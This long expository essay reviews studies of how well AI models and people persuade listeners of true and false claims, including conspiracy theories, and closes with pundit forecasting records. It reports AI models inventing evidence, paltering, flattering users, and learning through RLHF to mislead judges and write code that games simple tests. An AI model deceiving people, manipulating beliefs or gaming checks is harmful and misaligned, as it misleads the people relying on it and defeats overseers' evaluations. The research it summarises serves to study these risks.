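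Participants answered every question and said how confident they were, from 0% to 100%. They then discussed five of the questions by text message with "an advisor", for up to five minutes each, and answered those questions again. In the first three experiments, the participants were American psychology students and the adviser was GPT-4.5, a model that OpenAI has since withdrawn. Jones and colleagues assigned it an answer to argue for in each discussion and authorised it to lie. They warned participants that the adviser might not always be correct.

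In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer, and Jones and colleagues measured how many people switched to its side. In Experiment 1 participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and in Experiment 2 they didn't. Both experiments ended with a question the participant was unsure about. Experiment 3 assigned feedback at random and ended with the question each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the adviser had to talk them out of a true belief.

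| | Adviser always right before | Adviser always wrong before |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure listeners, feedback (Experiment 1) | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure listeners, no feedback (Experiment 2) | 90% | 89% |
| Confident listeners, feedback (Experiment 3) | 67% | 21% |
| Confident listeners, no feedback (Experiment 3) | 38% | 48% |

Some listeners would have switched anyway. Jones and colleagues put the chance of this at $(1-c)/2$, where $c$ is the listener's confidence. That gives about 40% for the unsure listeners and 3% for the confident ones.

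With feedback, people trusted the always-wrong adviser much less, but it still convinced 61% of unsure listeners right after they had seen it get four questions wrong in a row. Its 21% success rate with confident listeners was not clearly above chance. Without feedback, the adviser's record made no detectable difference. The always-wrong adviser convinced 48% of confident listeners and the always-right one convinced 38%, but this difference was not statistically significant.

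Experiment 3 suggests that feedback can build trust in an AI adviser, although Jones and colleagues conclude that trust starts high and that people mostly lose it instead of building it up. The adviser that had always been right persuaded 67% of confident listeners when feedback had confirmed its record, but only 38% when it hadn't. With roughly 50 people in each group, a gap that large is unlikely to be chance. The adviser was always wrong in the last conversation, so a confirmed record of good advice helped it talk two thirds of people out of a correct answer that they had been about 95% sure of. A generally reliable adviser can therefore do more damage with a single mistake than an adviser nobody trusts.

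Conversation also made false answers much more persuasive. In the last round of Experiment 3, the full conversation persuaded 42% of participants of a false answer, compared with 17% of those who saw only a line saying that the false answer was correct, with no reasons.

People who got no feedback were still selective about what they accepted. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, when the adviser disagreed with them, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was defending a true answer and 48% of the time if it was defending a false one. They rejected about half of its false answers but did not trust it less afterwards, much as the woman in the earlier worked example kept her estimate of the seller at 80% when she never learned the truth. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

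That caution may be partly reasonable. For each participant, Jones and colleagues chose four questions, two that the participant had got right and two that the participant had got wrong. Every adviser, good or bad, agreed with the participant on two of the four and disagreed on the other two. A participant who judged advisers only by how often they agreed with her therefore couldn't have distinguished one that was always right from one that was always wrong. Outside the laboratory, a bad adviser would disagree more often with people who are usually right about a subject, and those people might lose trust sooner.

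In Experiment 1, people rated the always-wrong adviser's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but most still took its advice in the last conversation. They also couldn't tell whether it had made honest mistakes or someone had told it to mislead them. They rated the likelihood of these explanations at 5.7 and 5.9 on the same scale.

### When the truth is easier to argue for

To measure the truth advantage, Jones and colleagues combined the first and last conversations of the experiments, using only those where the adviser's record gave no clue to whether it was telling the truth this time. In 677 conversations where the AI adviser disagreed with the participant, it succeeded 81% of the time with true answers and 71% with false ones. The gap depended on how confident the listener had been:

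| Listener's initial confidence | Success defending a true answer | Success defending a false answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 82% |
| 90% | 77% | 60% |

These figures come from a statistical model fitted to all 677 conversations. When listeners were only half sure, advisers had almost no advantage in arguing for the truth. More confident listeners were much harder to mislead if they were right, but only a little harder to correct if they were wrong. This is roughly what Mercier's account predicts, because someone with real knowledge can check the argument against it.

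Few answers had this protection. Participants gave only 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those were wrong, so only about 12% of all initial answers were both confident and correct. Jones and colleagues had chosen questions that mislead people, so confidence is probably a better guide to accuracy in everyday matters, such as which local shops are open on Sundays. But people tend to ask for advice when they are unsure, which is when the truth advantage nearly disappears.

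True answers also need an explanation to persuade better than false ones, because a bare answer contains no reasoning that could prove faulty. In Experiment 3, when participants without feedback saw only an answer that contradicted their own, they switched to it 25% of the time if it was true and 32% if it was false.

Some false answers were hard for the AI adviser to defend. One question asked when a jar would be half full if a sourdough starter doubled in size every day and filled the jar on day 10. The answer is day 9, but sometimes the AI had to argue for day 5. It gave up and admitted the right answer in 54% of those conversations. Across all the experiments, AI advisers gave up in 8% of conversations where they had to defend a false answer, and in only one of 1,467 where they had to defend a true one. When Jones and colleagues excluded the conversations in which the adviser gave up,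 the overall truth advantage was slightly smaller and just missed statistical significance. GPT-5, the newer model in Experiment 4, never gave up in 702 conversations, although they had by then removed the sourdough question and five others. More persistent advisers may therefore reduce the truth advantage.

Participants who said they knew more about physics, logic or probability got more questions right at the start, but the adviser seemed to persuade them just as easily. People who enjoy hard thinking were somewhat more resistant. The adviser was more likely to persuade people if it complimented them in its first message, even after allowing for whether the participant had opened by disagreeing. But Jones and colleagues didn't assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the success.

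### Human advisers and their own mistakes

An AI told to argue for a false answer is more like a liar than like someone who sincerely misjudges the truth. Some advisers in Experiment 4 were closer to sincere misjudgers, because they were people defending answers they had given themselves.

Jones and colleagues recruited American adults online and kept 386. Everyone first answered the 30-question survey, minus the six questions on which the AI had given up most often. Some participants then discussed questions with GPT-5, and others with another participant who had the same instructions to persuade. Jones and colleagues assigned answers to the human advisers regardless of their survey answers, so about half the time the advisers had to argue against their own choice. Listeners always got feedback, and the adviser was right in either all or half of the first four conversations. The conversations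 covered questions on which listeners had been about 90% confident.

Across all five conversations, listeners ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65%. In the last conversation, the AI succeeded 90% of the time after a perfect record and 55% after a mixed one. A perfect record barely helped the human advisers, who succeeded 51% of the time with one and 45% with a mixed record, perhaps because they explained things badly. When they had to defend a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the AI. One claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. A listener who learned that such an adviser had been right might reasonably have thought it was luck.

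The advantage of true answers was clearer for the human advisers. In the last conversation, they succeeded 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones. The AI succeeded 78% of the time with true answers and 63% with false ones, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance. The difference between the two gaps could easily have been chance, so we can't conclude that truth helps people more than it helps AI.

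For the question of whether a poor judge of truth can convince others, the most relevant figures are the human advisers' results in the last conversation, divided by whether they had originally chosen the answer they were defending:

| Answer the adviser had to defend | Adviser's own answer | Not the adviser's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| True | 56% | 74% |
| False | 43% | 26% |

Advisers defending a false answer succeeded 43% of the time when the answer had been their own and 26% of the time when it hadn't, as Trivers's theory of self-deception would predict. Among advisers defending their own answers, those who were right succeeded only 13 percentage points more often than those who were wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

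The evidence is weak. Jones and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison. When they tested whether the truth advantage depended on the answer being the adviser's own, they got $p = .051$ for the last conversation, just above the usual threshold of .05, and $p = .029$ across all the conversations where adviser and listener disagreed. There were 123 last conversations with human advisers, or about 30 for each figure in the table. With groups that small, the gap between 43% and 26% is about five people. In a simple comparison, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 15% of the time.

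The gap might also arise because the mistakes advisers make themselves are more tempting to everyone, rather than because the advisers are sincere. In the pilot study, 81% of people got the canoe question wrong, but only 12% wrongly thought that someone was more likely to win the lottery than to die on a one-mile drive to buy the ticket. Suppose 100 advisers have to defend the false answer to each question, and 81 of them believe the false canoe answer while 12 believe the false lottery answer. Suppose also that half of listeners accept the false canoe answer and only a fifth accept the false lottery answer, whatever the adviser believes.

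| | Defending their own mistake | Defending a mistake they hadn't made |
|---|---|---|
| Canoe question | 81 advisers | 19 advisers |
| Lottery question | 12 advisers | 88 advisers |
| Overall success | 46% | 25% |

These invented success rates produce a gap slightly larger than the real one, although sincerity has no effect in the example. Jones and colleagues' main statistical models allow for some questions being easier to argue about than others. That doesn't fully solve the problem, because a question with a tempting false answer may also have a true answer that is hard to convince people of. They found this with the question of whether 0.999 repeating equals 1, where the false answer was easier to defend.

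But tempting errors can't explain the whole pattern either. If an adviser got a question wrong, the true answer is probably one that people find hard to accept, so advisers should have done worse when defending true answers they hadn't chosen. They did better, succeeding 74% of the time, compared with 56% for true answers they had chosen. This also contradicts the idea that sincerity helps, and overall, advisers were about equally successful whether they were defending their own answer (50%) or not (48%). Perhaps someone who has just made a mistake knows what made it attractive and can explain to another person who made it where they both went wrong. Nobody has tested that, and with so few conversations, the pattern for true answers may also be due to chance.

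Reluctance could explain part of the low figure of 26%. Human advisers openly gave up in about 6% of conversations, often in their first message, and some never argued for their assigned answer. They may have disliked lying to a stranger for a small payment, which a practised swindler would not have minded. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving misleading hints to a random subset of advisers, so that some believe and others disbelieve the same false answer.

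If tempting errors turn out to be the explanation, that should not reassure listeners. Outside the laboratory, sincere people pass on false claims that convinced them, not ones assigned to them, and those claims are likely to convince others too. A man who believed in the herbal extract because it seemed natural and a friend had recovered after taking it will repeat these reasons to people who find them just as appealing. A liar could also choose a tempting falsehood, but would have to work out which falsehoods are tempting.

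### Why the experiments disagree

Fay and colleagues found that truth persuaded better in every experiment. Jones and colleagues found a clear advantage only among confident listeners. Several differences between the experiments probably explain the discrepancy.

Fay and colleagues' writers had to invent false information, and the human writers knew it was false. The 26% figure is weak evidence that people find it hard to argue for things they disbelieve. If they do, many of the human-written messages would have been unpersuasive. Fay and colleagues' AI writer was also a much weaker model than GPT-4.5 or GPT-5. Jones and colleagues instead supplied ready-made false answers, which slightly more than half of people in the pilot study had chosen without any persuasion.

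Listeners also differed in what they knew. In Experiments 1 and 2, participants' average confidence on the last question was only a little over 20%, and truth gave the adviser no advantage. A reader who already knows something about a claim can reject a bad argument for it, and may even take the argument as a sign that the claim is false. That would explain why false messages backfired for Fay and colleagues but mostly succeeded for Jones and colleagues.

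The bare answers in Experiment 3 showed no truth advantage, and Jones and colleagues concluded that the advantage emerges only through discussion. But Fay and colleagues' readers couldn't reply to the messages either, and truth still persuaded them better. Those messages argued for the claim, while the bare answers gave no reasons. Having reasons to examine may matter more than being able to reply. Conversation can expose a contradiction that would go unnoticed in a written message, as may have happened with the sourdough jar, but it also lets a skilled persuader respond to each doubt.

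Neither set of experiments is much like a patient deciding whether to stop her medication. Jones and colleagues' participants earned nothing for being right, cared little about canoes and gave their final answers within minutes of the conversation. People might resist more when their health is at stake, or might return to their old opinion after a week. But these advisers had only five minutes per question, while a friend or a favourite website can repeat the same claim for years.

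The results help to judge the earlier example of Adviser B. The AI adviser's results with half-sure listeners, 83% and 82%, closely match the version in which true and false claims were equally convincing. The human advisers' results with confident listeners, 65% and 33%, are close to the version in which false claims convinced half as many people. B becomes worse than no adviser when a false belief does more than one and a half times as much harm as a true one does good in the first version, and more than three times as much in the second.

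## Experiments with AI systems told or trained to persuade

Researchers can't order a person to believe something, so it is hard to say whether Jones and colleagues' human advisers gained anything from believing their own mistakes. AI persuaders remove part of this difficulty, because researchers can change one line of a model's instructions, or one stage of its training, and leave everything else as it was. They can also run the model through thousands of conversations and check the factual claims it makes. But an AI isn't much like a tonic seller. It never gets tired or embarrassed, and it can produce twenty factual claims, true or false, in a few minutes.

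### What makes an AI more persuasive

In the largest study of this kind, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 UK adults and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model that argued for an assigned side, and then rated it again. On average, their final ratings differed by 9.4 points from those of people who had no persuasive conversation. For GPT-4o, more than a third of the effect remained a month later.

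Tailoring the argument to personal information about the listener moved opinions only about 0.4 points further. Training a model with ten times as much computing power would move them about 1.6 points further. The instructions mattered more. Models told to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be as persuasive as they could. Models told to appeal to the listener's moral values moved opinions less than either.

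Post-training, the further training that developers give a model after it has learned to predict text, could matter even more. OpenAI's August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o are probably the same size, but the newer one moved opinions 3.5 points further. Hackenburg and colleagues also had an AI model with web access rate the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims, and its ratings agreed closely with professional fact-checkers' on a sample. It rated 81% of the claims accurate overall, but the newer GPT-4o's share was 12.5 percentage points lower than the older one's.

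| Change | Persuasion (points) | Accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Newer GPT-4o instead of older | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Picking the reply most likely to persuade | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Imitating the most persuasive past conversations | +0.3 (could be chance) | +4.9 |

The last two rows come from experiments on open models, which researchers can retrain themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would change the listener's mind. At every turn, it compared at least 12 candidate replies and chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This is a mechanical form of selection by assent, since the model chose replies without regard to their truth. Choosing replies this way reduced accuracy only slightly. Training the models to imitate past successes at persuasion made them more accurate, so what persuades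 people isn't necessarily false.

The reply-picker also produced something close to a persuasive but poor judge of truth. Smaller models made more false claims than larger ones with the same post-training. One of the smallest, Llama-3.1-8B, moved opinions by about 6 points on its own and about 9 with the reply-picker, according to Hackenburg and colleagues. With the reply-picker, it was at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o, a far larger model. The reply-picker was itself a version of GPT-4o, so the small model had expert help, but only with what listeners would accept.

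### Whether the false claims did the persuading

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a system combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would move opinions by 15.9 points. It would make 22.5 factual claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, while the average system made 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. A listener would therefore hear nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one from the average system.

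The better-supported explanation for this is that a large number of claims persuades people, and accuracy falls because a model asked for so many runs out of good ones. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the differences in persuasion between all the versions tested. Falsehoods themselves could also persuade, but once Hackenburg and colleagues accounted for the total number of claims, they found no sign that false ones gave any extra benefit.

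They also told one model to use made-up information, and it became no more persuasive. That was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, or one claim in forty. Still, the result is consistent with Allen, Tohidi and colleagues' finding that false information changed opinions no more than selected facts did.

If inaccuracy is only a by-product, a persuader loses little by telling the truth. That is encouraging, but it doesn't help a listener who has already heard seven false claims. She may remember some of them long after forgetting what the conversation was about.

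### The same model arguing for and against a falsehood

Most political opinions are not simply true or false, so these results don't show how well an AI can defend a false conclusion. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. They then talked with an AI that argued for or against the theory. Another AI model fact-checked the theories from the first three experiments and classified 91% of them as false.

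In every experiment except the third, the instructions allowed the AI to invent evidence. The table leaves out GPT-5.2, one of the four models in the last experiment, because it mostly did not follow its instructions.

| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
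| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be truthful | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

In the first two experiments, Costello and colleagues found no significant difference between the average effects of arguing for and against a conspiracy theory. OpenAI's safeguards made little difference, since the standard GPT-4o argued for the theory in 97% of conversations when told to. Large changes of mind were more common when the AI argued against the theory. In the first experiment, 16% of those participants moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% when the AI argued for it.

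Participants in these two experiments also thought the AI promoting the theory gave stronger arguments and more new information, and was less adversarial, than the AI arguing against it. They didn't find it more biased. But ratings pooled across all four experiments favoured the AI arguing against the theory, so this preference may not be general. People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent AI users were harder to persuade. Political views made no clear difference.

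Among the three newer models in the table, Claude made the fewest false claims and raised belief the most, while Gemini made the most false claims and raised belief the least. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but this result is another reason to doubt that the false claims themselves persuaded people.

### The instruction to be truthful

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The instruction reduced its effect by almost two thirds when it promoted a theory but barely changed its effect when it argued against one.

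There were two reasons for the reduction. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, the model didn't do so, and often ended up arguing against it as it brought in accurate information. Those conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points. In the other 85%, it did argue for the theory but raised belief by only about 8 points instead of 12. Together these give roughly

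$$0.85 \times 8 - 0.15 \times 14.4 \approx 4.6.$$

Costello and colleagues attribute the reduction largely to the model's failure to argue its assigned side. By this calculation, that failure accounts for about half of the reduction, and weaker arguments account for the rest.

The remaining 8 points came mostly from true statements. A model can mention a real government cover-up from decades ago, leave out why the present case is different, and let the listener draw the wrong conclusion. This is called paltering, and it worked even for models that were allowed to lie. In the first two experiments, belief in the theory still rose by about 11 points in the most accurate quarter of conversations, where a line-by-line fact-check might find little to correct.

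When told to promote a conspiracy theory, GPT-5.2 tried in only 21% of conversations. In most of the others it argued against the theory, and on average belief fell by 14 points. Developers can evidently build a model that is hard to use this way. But the other three developers' models obeyed at least 88% of the time, so anyone who wanted to spread a conspiracy theory could have used one of those.

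### Indifference rather than inability

When the standard GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories, its claims had an average accuracy rating of 67.5 out of 100. When it was told to be truthful, the average rose to 85.6. The model could therefore tell true claims from false ones fairly well, but truth had little influence on what it wrote without that instruction. Liang and colleagues' shopping assistant showed the same pattern.

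A model allowed to invent evidence is close to a liar. Hackenburg and colleagues' models, which were mostly told only to persuade, better fit Frankfurt's description of bullshit. Neither is like the sincere seller who can't tell whether his extract works.

The evidence that AI can persuade people of falsehoods probably also applies to a person who believes the false claims he makes. A listener who can't check a claim during the conversation is no better protected if the speaker believes it. The evidence for telling the speaker to be truthful doesn't apply to him, though. That instruction worked on GPT-4o because it had better information than it was using. A seller who is sure that his extract cures arthritis would still make the same claim if told to be truthful.

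### Corrections and sharing

After each conversation that promoted a conspiracy theory, Costello and colleagues told participants that the AI might have misled them, and a second AI then rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the conversation. The second experiment gave a similar result. False beliefs only a few minutes old are therefore easy to reverse, at least when someone has a full transcript of the deception and the listener stays to hear the correction. Both conditions are rare when a patient has just talked to a tonic seller.

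Corrections are harder to write when little is known about an event. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested an AI in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the September 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk. Talking to the AI lowered belief in conspiracy theories about these events by about 7 points compared with a conversation about something unrelated, and it worked better than a plain list of the known facts. After the Trump shooting, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the AI relied less on evidence than it had with older conspiracy theories and more on urging caution. A true position can therefore persuade people even when few facts are available to support it.

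The last of the four experiments on promoting theories measured people's willingness to spread a conspiracy theory as well as their belief in it. Before and after the conversation, participants wrote an imaginary social media post and said how likely they would be to share it. When the AI argued against the theory, the share of people willing to post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points. When Claude or Grok argued for it, that share rose by about 9 points, which could have been due to chance. This difference remained among people whose private belief hadn't moved towards the AI's position.

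Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about sharing something that might be false, perhaps because it could damage their reputation. In the earlier formula for expected harm, this lowers $d$, the chance that someone who accepts a false claim acts on it. But concern for reputation only discourages public acts, so it wouldn't keep a woman from stopping her medication at home.

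### AI against paid human persuaders

People might defend falsehoods as well as an AI does if they had a reason to try. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compares an AI with people who had a financial reason to persuade. Participants took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone. Others chatted with a persuader, either another person or the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The persuader argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they were defending.

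| Persuader | Correct answers when it argued for the right one | Correct answers when it argued for the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People working alone got 70.2% right, so Claude helped more than the human persuaders when it argued for the truth and did more damage when it argued for a wrong answer. Its effect seems slightly larger for wrong answers, at 15 points compared with 12, but there were fewer wrong answers to correct than right ones to spoil. Of every 100 answers, about 30 would have been wrong without help, and Claude's true arguments corrected 12 of them, or 41%. Its false arguments spoiled 15 of the 70 that would have been right, or 22%. For the human persuaders, the figures are 26% and 11%. By this measure, true arguments were roughly twice as effective as false ones for both Claude and the humans, close to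 the version of the Adviser B example in which false claims convinced half as many people.

Liu and colleagues ran a follow-up with another AI model, DeepSeek v3, and found it more persuasive than humans only when it argued for wrong answers. This comparison is less reliable because the human persuaders came from the first experiment.

Quiz takers became somewhat harder to fool as they went on. Claude started about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders and lost about one point per question. The decline was clear only when it argued for wrong answers. Some quiz takers stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer while Claude argued against it, and afterwards they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. The same experience with a human persuader made no difference. People who already know part of a subject may therefore be able to tell for themselves that an AI is unreliable,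 although Liu and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis.

Claude also wrote about 70 words per question, while the human persuaders wrote 14. It used words such as "absolutely" and "definitely" more often than they did, which statistically accounted for part of its advantage and is consistent with the confidence heuristic. But sounding certain was not enough, since DeepSeek used such words even more often and was less persuasive overall.

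### Training on human approval

In all these experiments, someone wanted the AI to persuade. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied whether a model could become misleading when nobody wanted it to persuade. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards a model for answers that people approve of, or that a second model predicts they would approve of. If people sometimes approve of wrong answers that look right, the training rewards those answers too.

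Wen and colleagues trained two small models, one to answer questions about long passages and the other to write computer programs. They trained the question-answering model in two ways, using either people's judgements of arguments or chatbot users' general preferences. To imitate a hurried human tester, they rewarded the programming model for any program that passed the two simplest tests. They then paid people to judge the models' work, allowing three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

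| Training | Wrong work judged correct before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' work was hardly more correct than before training. The question-answering model had learned to invent more believable evidence and to argue consistently for a wrong answer, where it had earlier contradicted itself. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its faulty programs could pass every test that the judges thought of. The judges spent at least as long on the trained models' work as on the originals', so laziness doesn't explain why they were misled. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the models gave more correct answers and misled people far less often.

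The trained models resemble a poor judge of truth more than a model ordered to lie does. They made mistakes of their own, and through training for approval they learned to present those mistakes well. A lie-detection method that had been almost perfect at spotting the output of a deliberately sabotaged model did little better than guessing on the output of these models.

These were weak models even for 2024, and judges with more time might have caught more errors. Later work supports the general concern. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reviews evidence that human raters tend to prefer answers that match a user's beliefs, which encourages the kind of flattery that can help lead chatbot users into delusion. The paper also notes that in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had become excessively flattering. However, Hackenburg and colleagues'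 reply-picker, which aimed to change minds rather than win approval, reduced accuracy far less than Wen and colleagues' results might suggest. Neither finding comes from repeating the 2024 experiment on a modern model.

Training can also teach a model to choose what to reveal. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, based their experiments on a theory called Bayesian persuasion, in which a persuader misleads nobody about the rules and still gets his way. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 30% chance that an extract works and will buy it only if the chance is at least 50%. The seller commits to publishing the result of a test that every working extract passes, but that three in seven useless ones also pass. If the extract passes, the chance that it works is

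$$\frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7 \times 3/7} = 50\%,$$

so she buys. This happens 60% of the time, although the extract works only 30% of the time. She knows exactly how the test works and reasons perfectly.

Cheng and You rewarded a small model for moving another AI towards a chosen opinion, and the small model became about as persuasive as much larger models. People who reviewed some of the conversations found the listening AI's changes of opinion reasonable, but that doesn't show that the same arguments would have persuaded them.

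### AI systems as the audience

AI systems increasingly read and compare claims on people's behalf, so they can be misled as well. In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Agarwal and Khanna, 2025), one model explained a correct answer neutrally, another forcefully defended a common misconception, and a third, the judge, chose between them. The judges sometimes picked the falsehood with high confidence. This happened least when answers were limited to about 90 to 120 words, and for most judges it happened more on ordinary questions than on ones designed to be tricky. All five models tested were small, and only the false answers were argued forcefully, so the experiment can't show how often a leading model would make this mistake.

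Models can also misjudge how well their arguments are doing. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models debate policy questions and privately estimate their chances of winning. The average estimate rose from 73% at the start to 83% at the end, after each side had read the other's objections. In 62% of the debates, both sides finished at least 75% sure of winning.

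## Field data on who gains an audience

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers decided who would speak to whom. Outside experiments, speakers have to attract an audience first, and competition for listeners might weed out those who are often wrong. Testing this requires comparing speakers' records of accuracy with the size of their audiences, but few public speakers have a record that anyone can check.

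### Tetlock's forecasting study

The psychologist Philip Tetlock built such records himself. He recruited 284 people whose work included commenting or advising on politics and economics, and by 2003 he had collected 82,361 of their forecasts, according to Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007), in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*. He published the results as a book in 2005. The experts usually rated the chances of three possible outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%, according to an online chapter named after the book, *Expert Political judgment*. Metaxas and Leigh (2013), in *The Predictive Power of Political Pundits*, count only 27,450 judgements, probably because they treat each set of three probabilities as one.

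Tetlock scored the experts on calibration and discrimination. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination.

The experts were overconfident. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that when they were 90% sure of something, it happened about 70% of the time. A common overall score is the average squared gap between the forecast and the result, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. For these forecasts it would be

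$$0.7 \times (1 - 0.9)^2 + 0.3 \times (0 - 0.9)^2 = 0.25,$$

which is exactly what someone would get by saying "50%" every time. The experts did know something, since 70% is well above half, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit.

Tetlock also compared the experts with an imaginary chimp that gives each of the three outcomes an equal chance. Metaxas and Leigh report that the experts beat the chimp on discrimination, lost to it on calibration and came out slightly ahead overall. The loss on calibration is less embarrassing than it sounds, because exactly one of the three outcomes always happens, so the chimp's one-in-three forecasts must come true a third of the time. It is more worrying that the experts barely outperformed well-informed amateurs and did no better than simple statistical rules. *The trouble with experts* argues that tests of prediction severely underestimate the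 value of expert opinion, and blames politicians for seizing on experts' most extreme views.

How experts thought mattered more than their political views. Using terms from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Tetlock distinguished hedgehogs, who explain everything with one big idea and are very confident in it, from foxes, who draw on many ideas and criticise themselves. Foxes were better on both calibration and discrimination, though they didn't beat the simple rules either. But Tschoegl and Armstrong note that Tetlock could more easily push foxes into giving probabilities that added up to more than 100%.

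### Fame and accuracy

Readers of Tetlock's book disagree about whether famous experts are less accurate. Menand, in *Everybody's an Expert*, quotes Tetlock as saying that experts in demand were more overconfident than their obscure colleagues. Reason's *Expert Predictions Often Aren't* repeats Menand's stronger claim that better-known experts are less reliable. But Metaxas and Leigh say that Tetlock measured fame by Google hits and found no difference in accuracy. Both findings could be right, because famous experts might know slightly more but lose that advantage by exaggerating. The relationship between fame and accuracy is probably small, since careful readers can describe it as either negative or absent.

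Even if accuracy and audience size were unrelated, some inaccurate advisers would have large audiences. Out of 1,000 advisers, about 40 would be in both the least accurate fifth and the most popular fifth. If accuracy and popularity had a fairly strong correlation of 0.5, there would still be about 8, assuming that both follow a bell curve.

The link between hedgehogs and fame seems firmer. The Jerusalem Post's *The problem with punditry* reports that hedgehogs make more mistakes but get more Google hits. Causation could run either way. In his interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Tetlock imagined a producer choosing between an expert who confidently predicts a coup in Saudi Arabia and one who expects the status quo to continue. The producer will pick the first expert, so television may select people who were already overconfident. Fame may also make experts overconfident, since those whom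 producers reward for bold claims have a reason to make more of them and may come to believe them.

Deliberate showmanship is a less likely explanation for the poor scores. Tetlock collected the experts' forecasts privately and guaranteed them anonymity, so they had nothing to gain by exaggerating. To find out whether fame makes people overconfident, a researcher would have to score the same people before and after they became well known.

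Hedgehogs may also survive because some of their customers use them sensibly. Tschoegl, who spent six years in Tokyo forecasting the Japanese economy for a bank, noticed that fund managers consulted several forecasters to learn the range of possible outcomes. An optimistic hedgehog and a pessimistic one marked the ends of the range, and their errors roughly cancelled out. A television viewer who hears only the optimist doesn't get this benefit.

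### Forecasts on television

Metaxas and Leigh searched transcripts of two Australian political programmes, *Insiders* and *Meet the Press*, from the three months before the 2007 and 2010 elections. In about 32 hours of television they found only 20 forecasts that could be proved wrong. They judged 13 of them correct. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 13% of the time, but one journalist correctly forecast the exact election date, which is harder than calling a coin toss.

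Journalists and other commentators on *Insiders* got 12 of 15 forecasts right, but six of the 15 were only about the election date. On *Meet the Press*, one of five forecasts was correct. Party strategists made four of the five, all favouring their own party. The scoring involved some judgement. Two of the forecasts counted as correct were that a Labor government could win the public over to its mining tax, and Leigh was a Labor member of parliament.

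The sample is far too small to rank anyone, but it is useful for showing how rarely pundits said anything viewers could check. One, for example, advised viewers to "Watch Canning", a constituency where Labor's candidate then lost but did better than her party did statewide. Tetlock told Big Think that famous pundits almost never make forecasts that events could prove wrong, so nobody knows their track records.

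The woman in the earlier example had to check 30 claims on average before she rated an unreliable seller no better than a coin toss. At one forecast every 96 minutes, a viewer would need to watch 48 hours of these programmes to hear that many claims, and they would come from two dozen different people. Television audiences are therefore in much the same position as the participants in the photograph experiment who got no feedback.

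### Measuring the skill of financial influencers

Stock tips are easier to check, because prices soon show whether a tip was good. *Finfluencers* (Kakhbod, Kazempour and colleagues, 2024) examined 72 million posts from July 2013 to the start of 2017 by more than 29,000 people on StockTwits, a social network for investors.

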